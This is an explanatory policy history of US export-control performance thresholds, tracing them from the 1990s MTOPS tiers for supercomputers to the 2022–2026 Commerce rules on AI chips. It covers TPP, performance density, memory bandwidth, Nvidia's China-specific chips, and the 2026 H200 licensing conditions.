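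The 1996 rule also sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mostly close allies, could buy computers of any speed without an individual licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, India, Pakistan and the former Soviet Union, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military and weapons-related ones. Tier 4, the states that the US government considered sponsors of terrorism, faced stricter rules.

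The 2,000 MTOPS limit was well below what the study considered controllable. It makes more sense as a rule against knowingly supplying a foreign military than as a way to prevent that military from getting such computers. It could work only if the seller knew who the real buyer was, so the rule also required exporters to keep records of the end user and end use of every computer at or above the limit.

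In a law of November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and to report on it after shipment. The president had to send Congress a report before changing this notification level, and in 1999 a change took about 180 days to come into force.

The limits kept rising anyway. The table shows the definition of a supercomputer until 1994 and the Tier 3 limit after that. Its figures come mainly from the rules themselves, including the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and an October 2000 rule in the Federal Register (2000). The figure for 2002 comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), and the last two come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation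 of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

| Date | Limit | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Tier 3 civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers from January 2000) |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS, up from 20,000 | Tier 3 |
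| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3; Tier 2 merged into Tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, as the president announced |
| April 2006 | New unit, weighted teraflops (WT) | All computer limits |
| Before March 2023 | 29 WT | Control-list entry for digital computers |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | Control-list entry for digital computers |

The Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in the six years to 2002. Each increase exempted ordinary business computers from the controls, but also machines whose speed had worried officials a year or two earlier.

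### The auditors' objections

GAO repeatedly criticised these increases. Its early work challenged the claim that buyers in Tier 3 could get fast computers anyway. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from September 1998, reported that American makers had lost no sales in those countries to foreign competitors. Its analysis suggested that no foreign source was supplying machines above 2,000 MTOPS there without restrictions.

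This does not quite contradict the Stanford study, because Goodman and colleagues mostly argued that American machines would leak through dealers, upgrades and resale, which could raise the lower bound even without foreign competitors. But GAO's evidence still matters, because a government willing to pay for tighter tracking may be able to hold a lower limit when fast computers come only from American suppliers than when there are foreign rivals.

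In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration declared computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. GAO told Congress the next year that it could not assess this justification, since neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable" was clearly defined or appeared in any law or regulation. The whole policy depended on the uncontrollable level, but estimates of it differed. The Stanford study had expected it to reach 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, two years before the government put it at 6,500.

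The same testimony, summarized in GAO's *Export Controls*, made the more basic criticism that the government had not stated which security interests the limits protected at each level of performance, or how countries of concern could benefit from faster machines. In the Stanford framework's terms, officials were estimating the lower bound and neglecting the upper one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) similarly criticized the president's report on the January 2001 increase for failing to address all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new levels.

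GAO criticized the 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS most harshly. It found that the official justification focused on availability. As quoted in IT World Canada's *GAO*, the auditors called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently "premature, given market conditions", and objected that it relied on inadequate information from the computer industry.

Raising a speed limit without analyzing military uses can be reasonable if a country can already buy the computers freely, because listing what its army might do with them will not keep them away. The analysis matters most when availability is in doubt, because officials then have to weigh the value of a delay against the lost sales. GAO's doubts about availability in 2002 therefore mattered more than the lack of an analysis of military uses.

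### Clusters of ordinary machines

GAO's other main criticism concerned the measure itself. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective because countries of concern could link many uncontrolled computers to get more performance than the limit allowed.

Goodman and colleagues had considered clusters in 1995 and left them out of the lower bound. The networks joining workstations were then 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections in both capacity and delay. This hardly mattered for jobs that split into independent parts, such as some image analysis. For many applications, up to about 16 workstations could match a more integrated machine. But clusters were not competitive for weather prediction, where each part of the calculation depends on results from neighbouring parts. Goodman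 and colleagues criticised an advisory committee for assuming that clustered workstations would run at 75% efficiency, which they considered far too optimistic for most work.

Even so, they judged that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. In 1995 a limit on single machines was therefore still useful, but only against the minority of programmes that needed tightly connected processors or lacked the space for a cluster or network. Better networks and software would shrink that minority.

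Citing clustering as a criticism of higher limits is awkward, because it is also a reason to raise them. If ordinary machines can be combined, the real lower bound is above the speed of any one of them. The State Department made much the same point in 2002, when it agreed with some of GAO's findings but replied that clustering had made limits on supercomputer sales less effective. The Commerce Department disagreed with the findings. GAO's two criticisms are still compatible, because the auditors were asking for a comprehensive study of what controls could achieve, which changing the MTOPS limit would not have provided.

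Industry also wanted to replace the measure. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records computer makers' argument that MTOPS was outdated, and critics' complaints that the government had not justified looser controls on security grounds. Makers had an interest in higher limits, but the Stanford study, which Commerce paid for, had separately found that CTP's omissions might have become serious enough for the government to reconsider using it.

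### The new measure of 2006

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, agreed on a replacement formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US law the following April. The formula calculates adjusted peak performance (APP), which is the peak rate at which a computer's processors can add and multiply floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, adjusted for the type of processor. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), and a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

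An exporter calculates a computer's adjusted peak performance by multiplying each processor's peak speed by a weight and adding up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The limit of 70 weighted teraflops (WT) therefore allows a peak speed of about 233 teraflops for a computer built from non-vector processors, but only about 78 for one built from vector processors.

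APP is much simpler than CTP, with no sliding discounts for the number of processors. Goodman and colleagues had pointed out that CTP wrongly treated machines with the same score as equally useful for every job. APP partly corrected this with weights that account for some designs getting more scientific work out of the same peak speed.

Otherwise the approach stayed the same. APP is still a theoretical figure that ignores the size and speed of memory, and the limit applies to one computer at a time, so it did not address clusters. APP also excludes all arithmetic below 64 bits, which CTP had counted at a reduced rate. That suited the scientific programs of 2006, but AI developers later relied on much shorter numbers, and BIS created a separate measure for their chips, total processing performance.

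Even with a better formula, the reasons for choosing a particular limit were still missing. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's case for the new level did not fully address the requirements of the 1998 defence act, which Congress had passed in November 1997.

Officials now justify higher limits by citing the civilian market, as they did when Wassenaar members agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit from 29 to 70 WT. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, large servers with 32 processor sockets were close to the old limit and would probably exceed it with the next generation of processors. Banks, hospitals and genetics researchers were also buying more database servers. Members thought 70 WT would leave enough room for a few years' growth. The published explanation for the computer limit mentions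 no military application that needs more than 29 WT, or more than 70.

BIS expected the change not to affect the number of licence applications, because the limit was only keeping pace with the technology. As with fast oscilloscopes, raising the limit keeps it selective, and the limit may slow a rival that needs the fastest computers. But a weapons designer whose problem needs a fixed amount of computing will eventually be able to solve it on a machine below the limit.

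## The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Officials repeatedly raised the limit on computers as ordinary machines got faster. In October 2022 they set a limit of 4,800 for AI chips. A year later they kept that figure and added stricter conditions for chips below it.

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and other makers first designed for video games. A GPU has many small processors that do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once, and training an AI model consists mostly of such arithmetic. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers link many chips, which constantly exchange results. The chip rules therefore started from how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

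### Two conditions in 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 on the Commerce list. A chip needed a licence for China if it both had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and all its connections except those to working memory.

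The score is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was a standard chip for training AI models. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* puts its speed at 312 trillion operations per second and its chip-to-chip connection, NVLink, at 600 GB/s. A fuller specification table from Nvidia gives the speed at each length:

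| Length of the numbers | Peak operations per second, in trillions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8 bits | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4 bits | 1,248 | 4,992 |

A chip's highest score counts, so the A100 scored 4,992 and needed a licence. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them, but BIS requires exporters to use the speed for ordinary, dense data.

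Of the lengths in the table, the computer limit counts only 64 bits, where the A100's performance is unremarkable. One A100 would have fallen far below the 2022 limit for computers of 29 weighted teraflops, so officials needed a separate measure.

BIS did not explain in the rule why it chose 4,800 and 600, but the A100 exceeded the first figure by only 4% and matched the second exactly. The drafters very probably chose the limits to catch that chip, an approach that can work well until the manufacturer changes the product.

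Most licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards containing even one such chip. A commenter objected that this would catch civilian products that happened to contain a controlled chip, and proposed exempting them if the chip had not been put there to avoid a licence. BIS refused because sellers could then ship controlled chips inside other products. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule is looser, since it depends on whether the controlled part is the product's "principal element".

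### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, based on the A100 and its faster successor, the H100. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they were basically identical to the originals except for slower connections and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. The slower 64-bit arithmetic didn't affect the H800's status under 3A090, because the score depended on arithmetic with shorter numbers. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a connection slower than 600 GB/s put it outside the entry, however fast it calculated.

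The drafters had anticipated that a chip's connection might be slowed in a way that reprogramming could reverse. The entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so such a chip still needed a licence. Nuclear suppliers had written similar rules for software that raises a machine's performance. Neither approach covers a chip built with a slower connection.

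Regulating the transfer rate made some sense, because chips that wait for each other's results do less useful work, as the Stanford study of 1995 had found with clusters of workstations. But a moderately slower connection does not reduce how fast each chip can calculate, and engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s.

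The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it reported learning that certain chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS removed the transfer rate from entry 3A090 so that processing performance alone could subject a chip to control, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rules.

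The 2023 rule could mislead an exporter about the transfer rate. In reply to a comment about how to calculate it, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", but the revised text of 3A090 has no such condition. Two legal summaries, JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* and one in the National Law Review, list it as removed. 3A991, a much less restrictive entry for less powerful chips, still includes a transfer rate of 150 GB/s.

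BIS still saw a use for limits on connections. In the same document it invited proposals for technical features that would exempt a chip from the controls by preventing anyone from using large numbers of them to train a powerful model. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with each other but exchange data with anything outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The 2022 rule had set its threshold at 600 GB/s and applied it to each chip instead of a group. Officials evidently thought that a limit on connections could prevent large-scale training if, unlike the 2022 limit, it was strict enough and applied in the right place.

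### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule gave the processing score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a clearer definition. The exporter takes the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and the industry counts it as two operations. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

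For the A100 this gives 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as before. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

Exporters had complained that the old wording was hard to apply. It covered almost any kind of operation, including the manipulation of individual bits, and one commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". Another worried that the entry could cover parts for network routers, which BIS said it had never intended.

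The revision also fixed a problem in how BIS defined the length of the numbers. The 2022 definition used the longest input or output of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products at 32 bits to avoid losing accuracy. Read literally, the definition made such an operation 32 bits long, which would have doubled the A100's score to 9,984. That difference matters because chip designers aim for scores a few percent below the limit. The 2023 definition counts only the length of the numbers being multiplied.

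### Performance density

BIS's second new measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon on which a chip's circuits are made. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, according to Nvidia, so the chip's performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

Only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so adding memory to a package, or silicon made with older technology, does not lower the chip's density.

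BIS introduced the measure because a buyer could otherwise replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided the A100's circuits among three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, about a third of the main limit, but the same density as the original, 6.04. A limit on TPP alone would not cover any of them. The 2023 rule would control all three, because its stricter tier includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density limit, like the others, is just below the A100's figure.

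The density limit doesn't prevent anyone from combining weaker chips, but it probably makes this more expensive. Low-density chips need more silicon for the same amount of work, so a buyer who combines many of them to get a large computing capacity has to pay for more silicon, and usually for more power and connections. The limit therefore discourages combining chips without requiring BIS to track who owns how many.

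### Two tiers

The revised entry 3A090 has two paragraphs, and a chip can come under either of them in two ways:

| Paragraph | First way | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

BIS described the first tier as the most powerful data-centre chips, which concerned it most. The second tier consists of less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

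Applications to send first-tier data-centre chips to China face a presumption of denial. For the second tier, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller with a written purchase order notifies BIS before the first shipment to China, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review the notification. If they raise no objection, the sale can go ahead without a licence, unless the buyer is military or another restriction applies. BIS expected the revision to produce about 3,000 of these notifications a year but only 200 licence applications. The second tier therefore serves partly to show officials who is buying chips they may well allow.

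The rule also extended the licence requirement from China to several dozen other countries where BIS feared diversion, and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. For most of the added countries, officials presume approval instead of denial.

A factory outside the United States may make a chip for a Chinese designer without knowing its TPP. US rules can cover such a chip if its production relies on American technology. BIS therefore gave factories a simpler warning sign, which is a planned product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory used with AI chips). A factory can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the die and its own manufacturing process. The 50 billion figure is also slightly below the A100, which has 54.2 billion. A chip that exceeds it is not automatically controlled, but the factory has to find out whether it is.

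### Chips for games and workstations

Removing the transfer-rate condition made it harder to keep ordinary graphics chips out of the entry. A gaming card usually communicates through a computer's standard slot, which is much slower than NVLink. Nvidia's specification table lists 64 GB/s for the A100's standard connection and 600 GB/s for NVLink. The condition that had let the A800 through had therefore probably also excluded most gaming and workstation chips, whatever their processing speed.

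BIS replaced it with a test of purpose. A note exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Such a chip can exceed the density limits without needing a licence under 3A090. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, it is controlled, but it qualifies for the same notification procedure as second-tier data-centre chips. The combined result for sales to China is:

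| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither designed nor marketed for them |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Notification |
| TPP below 4,800, but density puts it in 3A090.a | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Exempt from 3A090 |
| Within 3A090.b | Notification | Exempt from 3A090 |

BIS's reason was that the stricter limits should not "increasingly control" chips for other uses as technology improves. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example of what the note exempts. But the exemption will cover less over time because its ceiling is fixed. The MIT researchers found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles about every 1.4 years. If gaming chips improve at a similar rate, more of them will pass 4,800 and require notification, even though their buyers and uses are the same.

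As with other purpose tests, identical items can have different legal status, here because their makers advertise them to different customers. BIS recognised that its wording was imprecise and asked the public how to define more specifically the chips that are not meant for data centres.

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rules and summarised them under 78 topics, none of which mentions gaming or workstation chips by name. This would be unsurprising if the transfer-rate condition had kept most of these chips outside the rules. The closest comment was a general warning that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it restricted companies "from selling consumer technologies worldwide". Another commenter feared that a separate rule on supercomputers could block the shipment of a standard laptop used in one. BIS answered that its definition of a supercomputer had clear technical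 limits.

### Working the H20 through the limits

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to meet the 2023 limits. It is usually listed with a TPP of 2,368 (148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits) and a performance density of about 2.9. These figures imply a die of just over 800 square millimetres, nearly as large as the A100's.

The H20 is a data-centre chip, so the exemption for other chips does not apply, and it has to pass all four tests:

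| Test | H20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a: TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | Outside, at about half the limit |
| 3A090.a: TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | Outside, because of density |
| 3A090.b: TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Outside, because TPP is 32 too low |
| 3A090.b: TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Outside, because of density |

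The H20 falls outside the third test only because its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, as its density is within the controlled range. Its TPP is high enough for the fourth test, but its density is about 9% below the 3.2 threshold. Margins this small are unlikely to be a coincidence. Nvidia could sell the H20 to ordinary civilian buyers in China without a licence or even a notification under 3A090. The chip still came under the lighter entry 3A991, but that entry requires licences for very few destinations.

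Unlike the A800, the H20 was much slower at the arithmetic that BIS regulated. The MIT researchers compared Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, the B300, with the fastest chips the company could export under each set of limits. The B300's TPP was 3.54 times that of the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits and 23.6 times that of the best chip allowed under the limits in force in early 2025, whose TPP and density figures date from the 2023 rule. The revision therefore cut the speed of the best exportable Nvidia chip to about 15% of what the 2022 rule allowed, and a buyer would need six or seven H20s to match the chip it replaced. Because the H20 is cheaper, the B300 provides only about five times as much TPP per dollar.

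### What the number stands for

In 2022 BIS justified its controls on AI chips by writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, support autonomous systems in electronic warfare and radar, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. In 2023 it put more emphasis on "frontier" AI models, the most capable ones, which could help with weapons design, targeting and cyber attacks.

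One commenter doubted the link between advanced chips and China's military, citing research that China's weapons rely mainly on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons use older chips, but answered that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons. That answer supports restricting powerful chips in general, but not any particular limit.

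BIS did not connect 4,800 to any of these outcomes in its published reasons. It described the tiers by comparing chips with one another and by saying how useful they were for training large models. The separator entry's drafters, by contrast, stated how much highly enriched uranium a machine at the limit could make in a year.

By a similar calculation, a chip exactly at the main limit, which does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, can do at most about 9.5 billion trillion in a year. That figure is much less informative than a weight of uranium. A bomb needs a roughly known amount of material, whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve, and nobody knows in advance which abilities a model of a given size will have. A developer can also use thousands of chips. BIS could have published estimates of how long 10,000 chips at the limit would take to train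 a model of a certain size. Critics could then have disputed the assumptions, as GAO's auditors had wanted to do with the computer limits.

The policy's goal also made such an estimate seem less necessary. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". A commenter quoted these remarks to BIS, which replied that its rules were consistent with them. Under the older policy, officials raised the computer limits as technology advanced, so that rivals stayed a fixed distance behind. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a fixed limit makes sense, because the gap grows with every new generation of chips. With that aim, no particular level of performance is the dangerous one, and any lower limit would serve the goal better. The reasons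 not to lower it are the cost to sellers and civilian buyers and what Chinese factories can make for themselves.

BIS did address that last point, saying that its controls targeted key items that Chinese companies needed but could not get from Chinese manufacturers, and promising to adjust them if that changed. This resembles the Stanford study's lower bound. The rule is much vaguer about the upper bound, the speed that a specific military use requires.

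### A loophole, or the rule working as written

Nvidia's redesigns were lawful. The company built products to comply with a published limit, as manufacturers do with limits on noise or exhaust fumes. People disagree about whether this means the rule failed.

Those who see a loophole can cite BIS itself, which wanted to restrict the training of advanced AI, found that uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for it, and said it revised its rules "to prevent technical workarounds". *Whack-a-Chip (2024)* goes further, calling hardware-centred export controls futile in its subtitle. It recommends that the United States also track how efficiently Chinese laboratories use the chips they can still buy, since better software can make up for weaker hardware.

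On the other reading, a threshold is meant to separate sales that need scrutiny from those that do not, and a seller who stays on the permitted side is doing what the government asked. When a commenter suggested in 2023 that companies' own compliance programmes made new controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while keeping the best ones back (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Sales of weaker chips bring American companies revenue and may reduce demand for Chinese alternatives.

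Aarne and Petrie think that the 2023 revision covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, but it is also some evidence that the limits were set at sensible levels, because buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for controlled chips if the lawful ones were nearly as good.

The loophole reading fits the A800 and H800 better. Nvidia made them comply by reducing a property that mattered too little, so the government lost most of the restriction it intended. With the H20, Nvidia had to give up most of the processing speed, which is the purpose of limiting it. Whether that was enough depends on how well TPP and density describe a chip's usefulness, and neither includes memory. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to let them resume three months later, although the chip's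 TPP and density had not changed.

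## Memory bandwidth and the H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. It has about 15% of the H100's processing speed but can read data from memory about 20% faster. Neither TPP nor performance density reflects memory bandwidth, which matters more than processing speed for some AI work.

| | H20 | H100 (standard data-centre version) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 148 | 989 |
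| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth, in GB/s | 4,000 | 3,350 |
| Memory capacity, in GB | 96 | 80 |

### Why memory speed matters

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with each one. The arithmetic units often finish early and wait for more data.

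If a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and uses all of them for every token, the chip has to read 70 GB per token. At 4,000 GB/s, an H20 can do that about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. Each token also requires roughly 140 billion operations, which the H20 can perform more than 2,000 times a second. The H20 is therefore the better chip for a single user, and nearly all of the H100's extra processing speed goes unused.

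Companies rarely serve one user at a time, though. A chip can read a parameter once and use it for many requests, which reduces the reading needed per request. In this example the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at nearly 300. The H20 produces more text up to about 44 requests. Beyond that the H100 produces more, eventually almost seven times as much. These are theoretical ceilings. Each conversation also needs its own memory, which favours the H20, especially when conversations are long.

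In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so processing speed matters most. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, described the H20 as no match for Nvidia's flagship chips in training but suitable for inference, which means running a finished model. TPP is therefore a fair proxy for a chip's value in training but a poor one for its value in inference. This distinction has become less clear because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and generating those attempts makes the same heavy demands on memory as answering users.

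### A limit on memory chips

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as a separate item. This memory consists of stacked chips placed right beside the processor, which gives data a short, wide path. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory whose "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack) is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of 100 square millimetres is over the limit if its bandwidth exceeds 200 GB/s. According to BIS, every stack then in production was over the limit, so in practice the rule covered the whole product type.

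The rule mainly hurt Chinese companies that design their own AI chips, because almost all of this memory came from two South Korean companies and one American company. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese firm could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of the same kind of memory, even though it could no longer freely buy the memory stacks for its own chips.

### The H20 letter of April 2025

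On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia reported in a securities filing that the requirement also applied to any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, a measure that BIS had dropped from 3A090 in 2023. The H20's main chip-to-chip connection runs at 900 GB/s, 50% above the 2022 limit.

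The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement was in effect a new parameter threshold, which the government delivered by private notice. It resembles a catch-all control, but a catch-all normally depends on knowing something about a particular buyer, and this requirement applied to every buyer in China and described the goods by their performance.

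The threshold was badly defined because the filing gives no figures, only a comparison with one company's product. An engineer at another company could look up the H20's memory bandwidth but could not tell whether officials would count a chip with slower memory and a faster connection as a "combination". Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department was also restricting AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

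Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived. It then took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, $1 billion less than it had first expected, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders (Nvidia, 2025). The episode is evidence that meeting a published threshold does not protect a seller if the government later changes what it measures.

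### The reversal in July

In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results.

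The US government granted licences in August, but few sales followed. Nvidia reported earning about $60 million under them by February 2026, little more than 1% of its H20 revenue from a few weeks in early 2025. This time the obstacle was the Chinese government. After members of Congress proposed requiring chipmakers to build certain features into their products, it publicly questioned whether the H20 already had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied this, but says the questions discouraged customers.

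In September 2025 China's antitrust regulators also found provisionally that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. It had done so to comply with American law.

### The rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but has more memory and 43% more bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, turned the announcement into law.

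The rule moves applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the standard kind of working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth, in GB/s | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | About 25% below both limits |
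| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 | 0.4% below the first, 8% below the second |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | 8,000 | Above both |

The definition of total DRAM bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and its memory, whether the memory sits in the same package or separately on the board. The only exception is memory that the chip reaches over a connection already counted as interconnect bandwidth. All memory traffic must count toward one total or the other, so an exporter can't leave a connection out of both by arguing about its name.

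Having two limits also makes sense because, with a TPP limit alone, a manufacturer could pair modest processing speed with the fastest memory available, as Nvidia had done with the H20, and still qualify. A chip with the H20's processing speed and the B300's memory would exceed the memory bandwidth limit.

The new thresholds determine how officials treat a licence application. Entry 3A090 still determines whether a chip needs a licence, and the H200 does, at more than three times the 4,800 limit. In 2023, a chip just below 2,400 could be exported to China without a licence, but in 2026 a chip just below 21,000 still needs one. A badly placed limit is therefore less dangerous here, since officials can still refuse to license a chip that falls below it.

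In 2022, readers had to infer from the A100's data sheet that BIS had set its limits to catch that chip. The amended regulation of 2026 contains only the two limits and names no products, but in the explanation published with it BIS gives the H200 and MI325X as examples and describes the chips covered as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents". The MI325X falls so narrowly under the TPP limit that BIS probably chose the figure to fit that chip. American policy had moved from lists of named supercomputers in the 1980s to a general measure of speed, and BIS partly returned to the earlier practice by naming chips in its explanation.

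BIS does not explain in the rule what a Chinese buyer could do with a chip at 21,000 that it could not do with one at 15,000, or why the danger increases at 6,500 GB/s. It also does not reconcile the new policy with the April 2025 letter, in which the government objected to the H20's memory bandwidth. The H200 has 20% more bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times the processing speed.

### Volume, testing and screening

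Most of the rule's text sets out conditions, the most novel of which limits quantity. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP shipped to US customers for domestic use, counted from the product's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s for domestic use, up to half a million could go to China and Macau.

Almost every threshold since the 50 mA limit on separators has applied to each machine separately, regardless of how many the buyer has. A cap on quantity addresses that weakness. Setting this cap at half of a chip's American sales also has the useful side effect of excluding models made only for China, such as the A800 and H20, because they have no American sales. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

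But the cap is set relative to American purchases, not to an amount of computing that officials consider dangerous, so it rises automatically as American companies buy more. Each eligible product also has its own cap, so a Chinese buyer's total could include both H200s and MI325Xs. BIS says it aims to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That goal is much more modest than the largest possible lead Jake Sullivan called for in 2022.

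Other conditions protect American customers directly and have little to do with what a Chinese laboratory could achieve with the chips. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American use. The Senate had passed a bill with a similar purpose, the GAIN AI Act, in October 2025.

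An independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before export, but it may test only a sample that it selects from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the application. Only the first two have limits. Officials also learn the other two, and the chip's peak power consumption, without setting limits on them. The computer limits of the 1990s relied on calculations from the manufacturer's specifications, so testing the chips is a better check.

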